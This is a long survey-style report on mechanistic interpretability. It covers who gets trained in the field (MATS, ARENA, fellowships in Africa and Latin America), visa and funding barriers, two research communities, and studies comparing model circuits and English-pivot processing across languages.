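MATS provides much more money. It states that its standard compute budget is $24,000, twice what it offered in summer 2026. For winter 2027, it offers up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks. At $2 to $4 per GPU-hour, running two 80 GB GPUs continuously for the full 12 weeks costs about $8,000 to $16,000, so a participant could study a 70-billion-parameter model throughout the programme and still have money left.

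MATS reports in *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* that 631 people have taken part in its programme since late 2021. It says they have produced more than 220 papers and helped develop several research methods, including sparse autoencoders, and that 75% of its alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security.

When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 32 of the 123 respondents credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. The respondents chose to take part and were probably more successful than average. Even so, their answers suggest that people who can't attend miss out on connections, references and a stronger CV as well as the teaching, although they could partly replace the teaching by studying alone.

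After MATS, the programmer could apply for a job, a doctorate or another fellowship. Since early 2025, Anthropic has taken more than 200 people into a fellowship that includes interpretability, and over 65% of them have published work from it. Some people take more than one of these steps. Johannes Treutlein went from MATS to a doctorate at a Berkeley research centre and then to a job at Anthropic.

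### Countries, visas and remote places

ARENA's participants in summer 2026 came from the UK, the EU, the US, Canada, India and Argentina. Its report does not give the number from each country or the number who needed visas. ARENA advertised mainly on the 80,000 Hours job board, in established AI safety channels and on its own mailing list. It wanted applicants who already knew something about AI safety, but this also favours people who live near others in the field or follow it online.

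MATS has published far more about its selection. Its *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* compared results by gender and race, and found that 8.3% of men and 7.0% of women met the mentors' standard for summer 2026. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. MATS (2026) summarised 31 analyses of its selection process but reported no results by country, so outsiders can't tell whether an applicant from Nigeria has the same chance as an equally skilled one from California.

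MATS arranges J-1 visas, a US category for exchange visitors, for people who come to Berkeley, but it offers no visa support for London. It says that someone who has trouble getting a US visa can probably work from the London office instead. This mainly helps people who can already enter and stay in the UK. A programmer from Cape Town, for example, would have to arrange a UK visa without help from MATS.

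MATS decides on remote places case by case, largely according to the mentor's preference, and reserves them for exceptional candidates, according to its call for applications. The call doesn't give the number of remote participants. Remote work is easier during the extension, but participants must complete the main programme first. About 80% of those who apply for the extension are accepted.

A doctorate in the US requires a different visa, and refusals have become common. BUILA's *US visa refusals hit decade high* reports that in 2025 the US refused more than 60% of student visa applications from India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nepal. A travel ban in June 2025 also stopped student visas for people from 19 countries, more than half of them in Africa. These figures cover students in every subject, so they don't show how many interpretability researchers the refusals and the ban have kept out.

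Some of the training can take place where people live. In 2025, a part-time course in Sydney and Melbourne based on ARENA's teaching material ran full-day sessions on 14 Saturdays, with one teaching assistant working remotely. *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* reports that 19 of the 21 participants finished. Participants could keep their jobs and did not need a visa. But both cities are wealthy and have large universities, and a Saturday course could not offer the daily contact with working researchers that ARENA's participants have in London.

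### Programmes in Africa, Latin America and Asia

AI Safety South Africa ran a three-month research fellowship in Cape Town from January to April 2026, partly to give people who face strict visa rules elsewhere a place to do research. The ten fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the US and Switzerland, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. About one applicant in 100 got a place, compared with about one in 17 at MATS. This low acceptance rate suggests that the organisers could have filled a much larger programme, but it isn't a good measure of demand within Africa, because people applied from all over the world.

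Money was the main limit. The organisers had room for up to 15 fellows and estimated the full cost of each at $20,500. They planned to spend about $9,400 (46%) of that on the stipend and about $410 (2%) on compute. The standard compute budget at MATS is nearly 60 times as large. The cloud company Lambda later donated GPU time, so the fellows probably had more compute than planned.

None of this paid for interpretability research. The fellowship covered cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and people can work together, and one project tested when AI agents should share private information. Some members of AI Safety South Africa are interested in interpretability, though. At its 2025 end-of-year meeting, which fifteen people attended, one speaker explained how to steer a language model by editing its internal state, according to the group's *Community Update & Lightning Talks*.

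The Kenyan ILINA Program trains early-career researchers remotely. Its *Junior Research Fellowship* for 2026 combined weekly seminars from April to June with at least 20 hours a week of project work from August to November. Fellows received $5,000, about as much as MATS pays for three weeks, though MATS is full-time and in more expensive cities. The fellowship has a technical track for people who can program, but the announcement does not mention interpretability. ILINA has also sought $12,000 for each fellow through a funding request on Manifund, *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*. There, ILINA says it has helped talented Africans join leading fellowships and AI governance organisations, but does not say how many.

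Condor, which also works in Latin America, held a camp for 24 people in South Africa in November 2024. According to its report on Manifund, a third of the participants later applied for entry-level positions. All of these applicants passed the first screening, but only two reached the later stages. Participants also founded AI safety groups at two South African universities. By the end of the camp, fewer participants saw a lack of knowledge as a barrier to joining the field, but the number worried about funding had risen from five to ten.

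Other efforts in these regions focus on policy or testing how models behave. The University of Cape Town leads an AI safety hub with Canadian and British government funding and aims to train more than 20 researchers from at least seven countries, according to UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub*. AI Safety Asia teaches civil servants, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026). In June 2026, a three-day hackathon invited teams from Latin America, Africa and Asia to work on tools, evaluations and policy research, with a possible route to a fellowship. The *Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker* lists Schmidt Sciences, an American funder, as the hackathon's sponsor.

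These priorities are reasonable, because governments need policy staff soon and testing a model's answers requires less equipment than studying its internals. But an African student who wants to learn interpretability may still have to go to London or Berkeley, or learn alone. Rashid Kisejjere's talk for PyCon Africa 2026, a Python programming conference, offers a modest alternative. The talk, *Getting started with mechanistic interpretability*, introduces circuits and some simple hands-on techniques. Kisejjere is an engineer who specialises in African languages, and people who know both interpretability and African languages are best placed to label features in those languages.

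### Counting authors by country

A common way to measure where research comes from is to count papers by the country of the authors' institutions, which places researchers who have moved abroad under their new country. Michal Štefánik, lead organiser of the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), earned a doctorate in Czechia, held a research post in Finland and now works at Japan's National Institute of Informatics. This method would credit his work to Japan and omit the Czech university that trained him.

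Emigration can also hide the contribution of a country with few research jobs. *State of NLP in Kenya* (Amol, Chimoto and colleagues, 2024) surveys language technology for Kenya. Its first author works at Maseno University in Kenya, and others are at Kenyan universities, African companies or the Deep Learning Indaba, an organisation for machine learning in Africa. The listed affiliations also include universities in Minnesota, Manchester and Groningen. Counting one paper for every country listed gives Kenya, the US, the UK and the Netherlands full credit each. Splitting the paper between authors gives Kenya a fraction of the credit, and counting only the first author gives Kenya all of it. None of these methods records how many of the authors abroad grew up in Kenya.

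Counting papers by country can also hide where the training programmes' researchers come from. Joseph Bloom, a former maintainer of TransformerLens, studied at the University of Melbourne, took part in MATS and now leads a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute. His current papers would count towards the British total. Many employers that hire from MATS are in the US or the UK, so successful recruitment from other countries could make the figures look more concentrated in those two.

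Place of education, nationality and current employer therefore indicate different things about researchers. Employer is the best guide to who has access to hardware and closed models. Asking researchers which languages they read would be a better way to find out whether the field includes people who can read Swahili or Bengali than inferring it from any of the three.

### Two research communities

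Researchers' backgrounds also differ within the countries that dominate the field. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe two communities that study the internals of language models with similar methods but have different histories, funders and publication venues.

The older interpretability community grew out of natural language processing. By 2016 its members were testing what neural networks had learned about grammar, and in 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP, which soon became one of the most popular workshops at the field's conferences. The newer community began with image models. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's answer. This approach was new to people who worked on images. In 2021, Olah's former colleagues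 and others turned to language models, which other researchers had been studying with similar aims for years.

Many newcomers to interpretability had not studied language processing, or even machine learning, and came because they feared that AI could threaten human survival. Saphra and Wiegreffe name the training programme MATS as a key point of entry for them. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on internet forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up the development of dangerous AI. As a result, many language-processing researchers did not know how much interpretability work the newcomers were doing.

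The newcomers, in turn, overlooked earlier research. In 2023 the language researcher Jacob Andreas joked about "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Popular introductions to mechanistic interpretability often began the field's history in 2021 or 2022. One influential guide credited activation patching, the swap used in the France and Italy experiment, to a 2022 paper, although two groups had already used it on neural networks in 2020.

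By 2018, language researchers had learned that a badly designed probe can seem to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model. They responded by adding control tests and limiting how complex a probe could be. A newcomer unaware of this work might mistake what the probe itself had learned for information in the model. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that sparse autoencoders have many of the same problems, including weak evidence that the model uses what the method finds.

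It is harder to say what the older community overlooked. Its members had described single attention heads that behaved predictably, but Anthropic's researchers explained how heads work together. Given the sequence "ABABA", for example, an induction head finds an earlier "A" and predicts that "B" comes next, with the help of other heads that link each token to its neighbour. Saphra and Wiegreffe say this result excited language researchers too. They also find that newer papers more often use causal tests to check whether an attention pattern matters. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, supporters of mechanistic interpretability answered the charge that it rediscovered earlier work by arguing that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight.

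Language researchers also had complaints about the older work. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) surveyed people in natural language processing and found that they valued interpretability even when they did not work on it. But when asked what was missing, 25% of those who answered mentioned a big picture or unified understanding. The circuits approach offers at least a candidate for such an understanding.

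Saphra and Wiegreffe are both on the academic side, although they discussed the paper with Olah and Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the newer community. They assign papers to a community by the lead authors' networks and background, so the boundary depends partly on their judgement. But their main examples are easy to check, and the dates of the activation patching papers support them.

The split has narrowed since. Language researchers have adopted the word "mechanistic", partly because students and funders like it, and both groups now speak at the same workshops. An article in Transformer, an AI newsletter, criticised AI safety research as insular, and readers disagreed about whether this was still true. One replied that most MATS participants now publish at a major conference, while another, who runs a safety programme, thought the community still favours fast progress on research that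 fits its existing ideas. ARENA's latest participants included experts in epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics, so the newer community still draws many people from outside language research.

Funding for mechanistic interpretability may not last. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good, have given it millions of dollars. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a grant of about $1 million to ARENA alone. Saphra and Wiegreffe warned in 2024 that some of this support could disappear if the safety community lost faith in the approach. Google DeepMind has since deprioritised basic research on sparse autoencoders, and one ARENA participant in 2026 asked whether the course should spend less time on interpretability for similar reasons.

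### Whether the researcher changes the question

The best evidence that it matters who does the research comes from comparing the natural language processing and AI safety communities. Saphra and Wiegreffe find few technical differences between their methods, but the two groups have different interests. Researchers from language processing more often use ideas from linguistics and formal language theory, while those from the safety community concentrate on circuits and how they develop during training. Their tools are too similar to explain this difference, which could come from the researchers' education or from what their funders and conferences reward.

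Evidence about nationality is weaker. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes an African institute that would study risks in African settings, and *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) argues that safety filters built in English fail people who mix languages, such as Hindi and English, in one conversation. People who live with a problem are more likely to notice it. But these papers are only examples that fit the claim, and a researcher in Berkeley could ask the same questions with help from someone who speaks the languages. The African proposal also asks for computing power to evaluate frontier models, which is what the British and American institutes do.

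Where researchers come from can still matter when programmes choose them for their skills and teach them the same methods. Shared methods protect findings by making them easier to check, but they have less influence on which questions people ask. Hollowell's replication of the emotion study, for example, suggests that its main finding does not depend on who employs the researcher, but Hollowell could repeat the study only because Anthropic had thought of it.

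Selection by skill is also less neutral than it sounds. For its research track in machine-learning experiments, which includes interpretability, MATS ranked applicants in summer 2026 by

score = 0.50 × r × R + 0.35 × T + 0.15 × S

where R stands for research skills, T for technical ability and S for soft skills. T combines machine-learning engineering, software engineering and mathematics. The multiplier r depends on how closely the applicant's experience matches the projects on offer. It is 1 for a direct match, 0.85 for related experience and 0.60 for distant experience. Two applicants who both score 80 on every skill therefore end up with 80 points if their experience matches and 64 if it is distant. A linguist who knows five African languages could lose those 16 points unless a mentor already has a project that needs them.

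MATS has a good reason for the multiplier, since a mentor with 12 weeks needs someone who can start quickly. But its own analysis raises doubts about other parts of the process. Over three rounds, a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated them, and the analysis recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it. Mentors rate only the people who were admitted, who are fairly similar, and this makes any relationship harder to detect. References from AI safety organisations, which an equally able applicant who has never met anyone in the field can't supply, were the type most strongly linked to selection. They were only modestly linked to later ratings, and other information in the application could explain most of that link.

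Recruiting from more countries would probably do little by itself to change the research questions, because participants don't set the topics. At MATS, mentors set the research agendas and applicants choose among them. In Cape Town, the Cooperative AI Foundation set the topics, so fellows from Sudan and Switzerland worked from the same list. To get different questions, a programme would have to recruit different mentors or let participants bring their own projects.

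A direct test would compare the research interests of applicants from different countries before a mentor has influenced them. MATS may already have some of this data, because some of its mentors ask applicants for a research proposal.

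## Languages covered by 226 papers, and English circuits tested elsewhere

Researchers tend to test the languages they can read. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2025), in *Explainability and Interpretability of Multilingual Large Language Models*, counted which languages get studied. They searched three databases for papers whose titles or abstracts mention interpretability, large language models and multilinguality. Their search terms included the name of every language with more than a million speakers. They found 721 candidates, removed duplicates and read the rest for relevance, which left 250 papers. A second reading reduced these to 226.

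They call a language low-resource if it makes up no more than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that developers often use as training text. The classification depends on how much text is online, not on how many people speak the language, so Tamil, with more than 70 million speakers, and Basque, with fewer than a million, both count as low-resource.

Only 8% of the papers, or about 18, deal with low-resource languages. Among the papers on better-resourced languages, 30% cover Chinese, 16% German and 10% French.

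Most of the studies reuse methods developed for English or a few other well-resourced languages, with little adaptation. Studies of low-resource languages often use LIME or SHAP, ready-made tools that estimate how much each word of a text affected the model's answer. For example, researchers have applied them to hate-speech detectors for Sindhi and for Urdu written in Latin letters. These tools usually need only the model's outputs, so fewer than 18 papers can have examined a model's internals in a low-resource language. Resck and colleagues also found that low-resource languages appear more often in studies of practical applications than in studies of how models handle grammar.

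The figures are approximate. Resck and colleagues describe their work as a survey, not a systematic review, and say their judgements of relevance were partly subjective. Their keywords may have missed papers on languages with fewer than a million speakers, though they found some on Basque and Faroese. The search ended in February 2025, before several of the largest comparisons between languages appeared. It also excluded English-only studies, so the 8% is a share of multilingual research, and the share in interpretability as a whole must be lower.

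### Test sentences that depend on English grammar

Activation patching can be reused in any language because it works the same way in each, but the test sentences may not carry over. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the English version of the name task studied in GPT-2 small, in which the model completes text such as "John gave a drink to".

As a constructed example, the whole sentence in Hindi could be "Jab Mary aur John dukan gaye, to John ne Mary ko doodh diya", or word for word, "when Mary and John shop went, then John [ne] Mary [ko] milk gave". Hindi normally puts the recipient before the verb, and the marker "ko" comes after the recipient's name. A model that reads from left to right therefore has to predict "Mary" straight after "John ne", before it reaches either the marker or the verb.

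At that point, the sentence doesn't indicate that John is giving anything. The marker "ne" shows that he has done something, but he might have bought milk or opened a door. Many next words are therefore reasonable, whereas the English version clearly calls for a recipient. Even if the model predicts "Mary", it may not have identified her as the recipient, because "ko" would also follow her name in "John saw Mary".

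A researcher could move the verb forward, but the sentence would sound unusual. Asking "To whom did John give the milk?" would work better, but it changes the task to answering a question. The repeated "John" remains, so the model might well use the same attention heads as in English. But a low score could mean either that the model lacks the circuit or that the sentence didn't require it.

The name task can also be harder to score in Hindi. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* used this task partly because the right answer is a single token, which makes scoring easy. In Hindi script, the names Sunita and Sunil begin with the same letters. If the model's vocabulary has a token for those letters, both names may start with it. Subtracting one name's first-token score from the other's would then give zero, however well the model did the task.

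Researchers usually avoid this problem by leaving out words that the tokenizer splits. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a study of English grammar, uses only nouns and verbs that are single tokens. The same rule excludes far more words in a language that the tokenizer's vocabulary covers poorly.

Even the idea of an indirect object does not fit every language. In "She gave me a box", English word order shows who receives the box. Korean uses markers after the noun instead. *Analysis of the Penn Korean Universal Dependency Treebank (PKT-UD)* (2020), which revises a collection of grammatically labelled sentences, draws on guidelines that describe the label "indirect object" as unsuitable for Korean.

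Research that starts from English also misses questions that arise only in other languages. Japanese has two verbs for "give", *ageru* and *kureru*, and according to *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026), the choice between them depends on the speaker's perspective. Anyone translating the sentence about John and Mary into Japanese has to choose one, but a test designed in English would not examine how the model makes that choice.

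### The name task outside English

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, tested a Chinese version of the name task that they consider virtually identical to the English one. ChatGPT translated the names and 15 sentence templates, and native speakers checked the translations. Every name was a single token. BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, ranked the right name above the wrong one 100% of the time in English and 95% in Chinese.

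The team recorded how often each attention head made a large contribution across 50 sentences in each language. The English and Chinese frequencies had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.48 between the English name task and an unrelated English task. The heads that matter in English therefore tend to matter in Chinese too, although some of them seem to be active whatever the task. Path patching confirmed that the shared heads do the same jobs in both languages.

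To rule out the possibility that a model might share heads between languages only because it learned both at once, the team compared GPT-2 small with a Chinese-only model of the same size and design (a compressed version of CPM). Both models follow the same main steps, though with different heads. The Chinese model has no negative name movers, but it has a head that lowers the score of the repeated name.

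This is good evidence that models can learn the same steps from entirely different languages. But it comes from only one pair of models, and the Chinese one was much weaker. The Chinese model ranked the right name first among all possible next words 57.5% of the time, compared with 97.5% for GPT-2 small.

Franco and colleagues examined what the heads pass to one another by running the name task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese on mGPT, a multilingual model. They traced the directions in the activations that made each head attend to a particular word, and called these directions signals. The four languages mostly used the same heads but often different signals, so comparing only the heads can make two circuits look more alike than they are.

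When the team grouped the circuits by similarity, the order of the names in the sentence mattered more than the language. Among sentences with the same order, the circuits grouped by language, and those for Spanish and Portuguese overlapped most. The distance between two languages' circuits also rose with the differences in their syntax (a correlation of 0.83) and ancestry (0.88). The results for Gemma 2 2B were similar.

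However, four languages make only six pairs, and Franco and colleagues call this result suggestive. Spanish, French and Portuguese all descend from Latin, so the correlations may reflect little more than the difference between English and the other three.

### Making verbs agree with their subjects

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, studied how Google's Gemma 2B chooses between singular and plural verbs in English and Spanish, as in "the executive has" and "the executives have". They picked Gemma because its vocabulary of 256,000 tokens contains many whole words from other languages, and they removed any Spanish words that were still split into more than one token.

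In both languages, the model relies on the same attention head in layer 13. The head adds a signal for a singular or plural subject, and a small set of neurons in the feed-forward blocks reads the signal and raises the scores of matching verbs. To test whether the signal itself is shared, the researchers used English sentences to find the direction d that separates singular from plural subjects. They then changed the head's output on Spanish sentences:

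new output = old output ± α × d

Here α sets the strength of the change. Adding d made the model prefer a plural Spanish verb after a singular subject, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Apart from the verbs, the most likely next words stayed mostly the same. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between heads, because a direction found in English changed the model's verb agreement in Spanish.

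The languages share the last steps less fully. One neuron in layer 17 favours plural verbs in Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and French but not in English. The researchers found a similar key head in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B, but in Gemma 2 2B the English direction completely reversed the choice only for plural subjects. They warn that the result may not hold in other model families or in languages less closely related than English and Spanish.

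*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) extended the question to 29 languages and six models from five families. Its prompts resemble a grammar exercise, with "Conjugation of the verb" followed by an infinitive, "in present tense" and a pronoun. For the Spanish verb *meter* (to put), the right form is *meto* after "I" and *metes* after "you". The model's vocabulary splits these into "met" + "o" and "met" + "es", so the prompt can include "met" and leave the model to choose the ending.

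The team copied one head's output from the "you" prompt into the "I" prompt and calculated

recovery = (D_patched − D_I) / (D_you − D_I)

where D is the score for "es" minus the score for "o". Recovery is 0 if the head makes no difference and 1 if it fully restores the preference for "es". Repeating this for every head gives a map of the heads that matter in a language, and the team measured how closely the maps for two languages correlate.

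Among the 24 languages whose verbs change in this way, the average correlation was 0.59. This average ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on which grammatical persons the team compared, and individual pairs of languages varied much more. The maps don't show whether a head raises or lowers the correct ending's score, so two languages can look similar even if a head has opposite effects in them.

Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish verbs do not change with the subject in these tests. To include them, the team used a simpler measure, the rise in the correct word's score. In every model family, the maps for these four languages resembled those of the 24 languages much less than the 24 resembled one another.

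English falls in between, because its present-tense verbs normally change only after "he", "she" or "it". In all six models, the English map was closer to those of the 24 languages when the English verb had to change. A researcher who studied agreement only in English could therefore find the right heads but underestimate how much models use them in other languages.

Gidi and colleagues also compared what the shared heads attend to, and found an average similarity of about 0.93. That is less impressive than it sounds, because they divided each head's attention into only three parts: the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else. They acknowledge that models may handle agreement differently in ordinary sentences.

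The filters limited the comparison too. The team kept only verbs whose two forms differ in the last token. *Meter* passes, but *conocer* (to know) fails because *conozco* and *conoces* are split into tokens differently. The team also kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, and only languages with at least 50 usable prompts in at least one model. Of the 34 starting languages, Irish, Persian, Slovenian, Ukrainian and Welsh dropped out.

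### How much difference to expect within one language

A correlation of 0.59 is hard to judge without knowing how much circuits vary within a single language. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measured this by grouping agreement sentences by how common their nouns are and repeating the circuit search on fresh samples from each group. Circuits from two samples of the same group overlapped about as much as circuits from different groups. On average, the circuits still kept about 90% or more of the model's accuracy.

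Because the search itself can make two circuits look different, a low overlap between languages does not prove that the model follows different steps. Wording also matters, since Rai and colleagues found that name circuits often fail on reworded English sentences. A convincing comparison would repeat the search several times in each language, vary the wording, and check whether the languages differ by more than repeated searches within one language do.

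Testing whether one language's circuit works in another is more informative than counting shared heads. Ferrando and Costa-jussà came closest to such a test when they used the English direction to change Spanish verbs.

### Tense and word order

The studies of agreement and the name task mostly look for what two languages share. Zhang and colleagues also tested a difference, which is that English changes "walk" to "walked" for the past while Chinese verbs have no past-tense form. They used English prompts with the pattern "Now I walk. Yesterday I also" and Chinese prompts with the same structure. They chose Qwen2-0.5B because BLOOM ranked the right Chinese verb first only 13% of the time.

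Three heads in Qwen copy the verb in both languages. Removing them lowered the right verb's rank among possible next words by an average of 142 places in English and 202 in Chinese. Two other heads make past-tense forms more likely and are active mainly in English. The final feed-forward blocks also matter much more in English. Without them, the share of cases in which the model ranked the right verb first fell from 58% to 18% in English, but only from 25% to 24% in Chinese.

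This suggests that the model adds English-specific parts to a largely shared circuit. But the Chinese prompts may have favoured that result. The two past-tense heads also promote Chinese verbs with the suffix *le*, which often marks a completed action. The template copied from English leaves *le* out, although Chinese speakers would often use it in a sentence about yesterday. The omission could help explain why the model was right only a quarter of the time. Prompts with *le* might also activate the supposedly English-specific heads.

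*Separating Syntax from Language* (September 2026) examines how models change word order when they translate. It tests mGPT, Llama 3 8B and the multilingual Aya Expanse 8B on ten languages. Its three test sets contain 197 phrases for whether the adjective comes before the noun, 154 sentences for where the verb goes, and 31 items for words such as "must".

In one example, the model translates "the green car" into French, where the noun comes first (*voiture verte*). The researchers copied activations, one layer at a time, from a prompt that translates "the red chair" into Dutch, where the adjective comes first (*rode stoel*). This is how the next word changed in Llama 3:

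| Layer copied from the Dutch prompt | Next word | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | *voiture* (French, "car") | Nothing |
| From layer 14 | *verte* (French, "green") | Word order |
| From layer 17 | *groene* (Dutch, "green") | Word order and language |
| From layer 19 | *rode* (Dutch, "red") | Word order, language and meaning |

The model seems to determine word order first, then language, then meaning. When results are averaged over languages, this sequence appears in eight of the nine combinations of model and sentence set. In the ninth, word order and language change at the same layer.

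The first step is the least certain. Copying a layer raised the probability of a word that differed only in word order by at most 10 percentage points on average, and by no more than 2 in mGPT. When all three properties changed, the probability rose by up to 65 points. The weak result for mGPT matters because mGPT is the only one of the three models known to have been trained on a balanced mix of languages.

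In Llama 3 and Aya, a single head had the most influence on word order. The researchers replaced its output with its average over prompts in another target language. The predictions barely changed when the two target languages had the same word order. Otherwise, they shifted slightly towards the new language's word order, but not towards the language itself. The effect disappeared in both models when the original target language was German, and the researchers could not explain why.

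These test sentences were also originally in English. The researchers translated them with DeepL, an online translation service, then corrected or removed any that did not follow the usual word order. For example, they excluded French adjectives that come before the noun. This filtering makes the contrast between languages easy to measure, but a model translating ordinary French has to handle both orders. The researchers tried 27 more natural sentences and found similar tendencies in mGPT and Aya, but the sample was too small to be conclusive.

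### Thirty-two languages

Together, the four comparisons by Zhang, Franco, Ferrando and Gidi and the word-order study cover 32 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Of these, 23 appear in only one study. None of the 32 is indigenous to Africa, the Americas or Oceania. The five studies also cover few aspects of grammar, and none covers tone, for example.

Hardware does not explain these gaps. The largest model in any of the comparisons has about 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on a high-end home graphics card. Franco and colleagues traced mGPT's circuits on CPUs alone, in 5 to 10 seconds per prompt.

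It is harder to find suitable words and a model that can do the task. Zhang and colleagues had to change models even for Chinese, which has far more text online than most languages. If no available model completes the sentences correctly, researchers have no successful behaviour to trace. Tests of this kind therefore reveal least about the languages in which models make the most mistakes.

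## Whether models process other languages through English

Researchers have used a direction found in English sentences to change which Spanish verbs Gemma 2B prefers, so the model handles the two languages with at least some of the same mechanisms. It may represent singular and plural in a way that isn't specific to either language. Or it may use English as a *pivot language*, converting Spanish into English, doing the work there and converting the result back, much as translators go through English when nobody can translate Estonian directly into Chinese.

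If models process other languages through English, studying them in English would reveal most of how they handle those languages. Assumptions common among English speakers could also affect the answers that people get in other languages.

### English words inside Llama 2

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Llama 2, an earlier family of models from Meta, uses English as a pivot language. English made up 89.7% of the training text and Chinese only 0.13%, although the Chinese text still came to 2.6 billion tokens.

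In the main task, each prompt listed four French, German or Russian words with their Chinese translations, then gave a fifth word for the model to translate. After the French *fleur*, the next token should be 花 ("flower"). The team chose 139 words that are a single token in both Chinese and English, so it could compare the probabilities of the two versions directly. The other two tasks were to repeat a Chinese word and to fill in the missing word in a definition. The team also ran all three tasks with German, French and Russian as the output language.

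It then applied the logit lens to every layer at the end of the prompt, reading each layer as if it were the last. In the first 40 of the largest Llama 2's 80 layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had a noticeable probability. From about layer 41 to layer 70, the English word was more probable, and the Chinese word overtook it only in the last ten layers. The two smaller versions of Llama 2 showed the same order.

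This looks like translation into English and out again, but Wendler and colleagues stop short of that conclusion because of what the lens leaves out. It gives each token t the score

score(t) = u(t) · h

where h is the activation and u(t) is the model's output vector for that token. Any part of h at right angles to all the output vectors adds nothing to any score, so the lens can't detect it. The team therefore measured how closely the activations line up with the output vectors in general. On a scale where a typical token's own vector scores 100%, the activations stayed at around 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% as Chinese took over. The middle layers must hold a lot of information that the lens doesn't pick up.

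Wendler and colleagues suggest that these layers represent the concept of a flower, along with details such as which language to answer in. The English word lies closest to the concept because Llama 2 was trained on so much English. On this reading, the model's concepts are biased towards English, but it does not translate.

A language may also appear to be processed through English for longer if few of its words are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English equivalent rose together, whereas in the other languages the English word's probability rose first. All of the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words.

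The test also could not have detected a third language in the middle layers, because it tracked only the output language and English.

### Steering French with English

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue for the stronger conclusion that models choose the important words of a sentence in a representation close to English. They had four newer models write 720 sentences each and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared inside the model.

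In one example, Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat sailing smoothly. The English words for "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in the middle layers before the model produced *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*. No English word appeared for *du* or *le*. More generally, nouns and verbs often had an English counterpart, but in Llama and Aya-23, a multilingual model from Cohere, articles and prepositions rarely did.

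The results for Chinese are the easiest to interpret, because no Chinese word looks the same as its English equivalent (as Dutch *water* does).

| Model | Training languages listed in the study | Chinese words with an English counterpart inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya-23 35B | 23 | 41% |

English appeared less often in models with more training languages. Schut and colleagues also consider model size as an explanation, because smaller models may have less room for separate representations. Aya-23 is evidence against this, since English appeared least often in it even though it has half as many parameters as Llama. But four models that differ in many ways are too few to show which explanation is right. The measure also checked only for English, so it would count a word as English even if its Spanish and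 Japanese equivalents appeared in the same layers.

Besides using the lens, Schut and colleagues steered the models towards a topic by adding a vector to the activations, such as the activation for "love" minus the one for "hate". They made vectors for 72 words in five languages and counted a success when the model used the target word in a coherent sentence. Vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. They argue that if concepts were independent of language, vectors from every language should work equally well.

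Another possible explanation is that all the languages share a direction and English gives the cleanest estimate of it. A steering vector is an estimate from a handful of sentences, and a model trained mostly on English probably represents English sentences more consistently. The vectors for the same word in different languages were fairly similar, especially in the early middle layers, which fits this explanation.

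Two other tests point towards shared facts. When the team damaged the activations and restored them piece by piece, the models turned out to retrieve capital cities in similar layers whatever the language. The team also mixed the activations for "the capital of Canada is" in two languages:

mixture = α × h(Dutch) + (1 − α) × h(English)

Changing α changed the language of the answer, but accuracy stayed between the levels for the two languages. The models tended to answer in English. These results fit Wendler and colleagues' view that models use concepts shared across languages but biased towards English at least as well as they fit the view that models reason in English.

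The team chose not to use sparse autoencoders. Training its own would have cost too much, and existing ones, such as Gemma Scope, were trained mostly on English text. Using those might have made the models appear to rely on English more than they do.

Schut and colleagues offer two ways to reconcile their findings with the earlier ones. A model may represent a concept in several ways but use only some of them when it writes. The tasks also differ, since Wendler and colleagues asked models for one obvious word, while Schut and colleagues let them write freely.

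### When English is not the main training language

This evidence would mean something different if the pivot were simply the main language in a model's training data. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested that possibility in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* with three 13-billion-parameter models. They compared Llama 2 with Swallow, a version of Llama 2 trained further on mostly Japanese text, and LLM-jp, which was trained from the start on equal amounts of English and Japanese.

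In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) compared a smaller Aya-23 model with Llama 3.1 8B and a version of Llama 2 adapted to Chinese. They tracked 13 languages instead of two, so they could detect pivot languages other than English.

| Model | Training text | Main language in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English |
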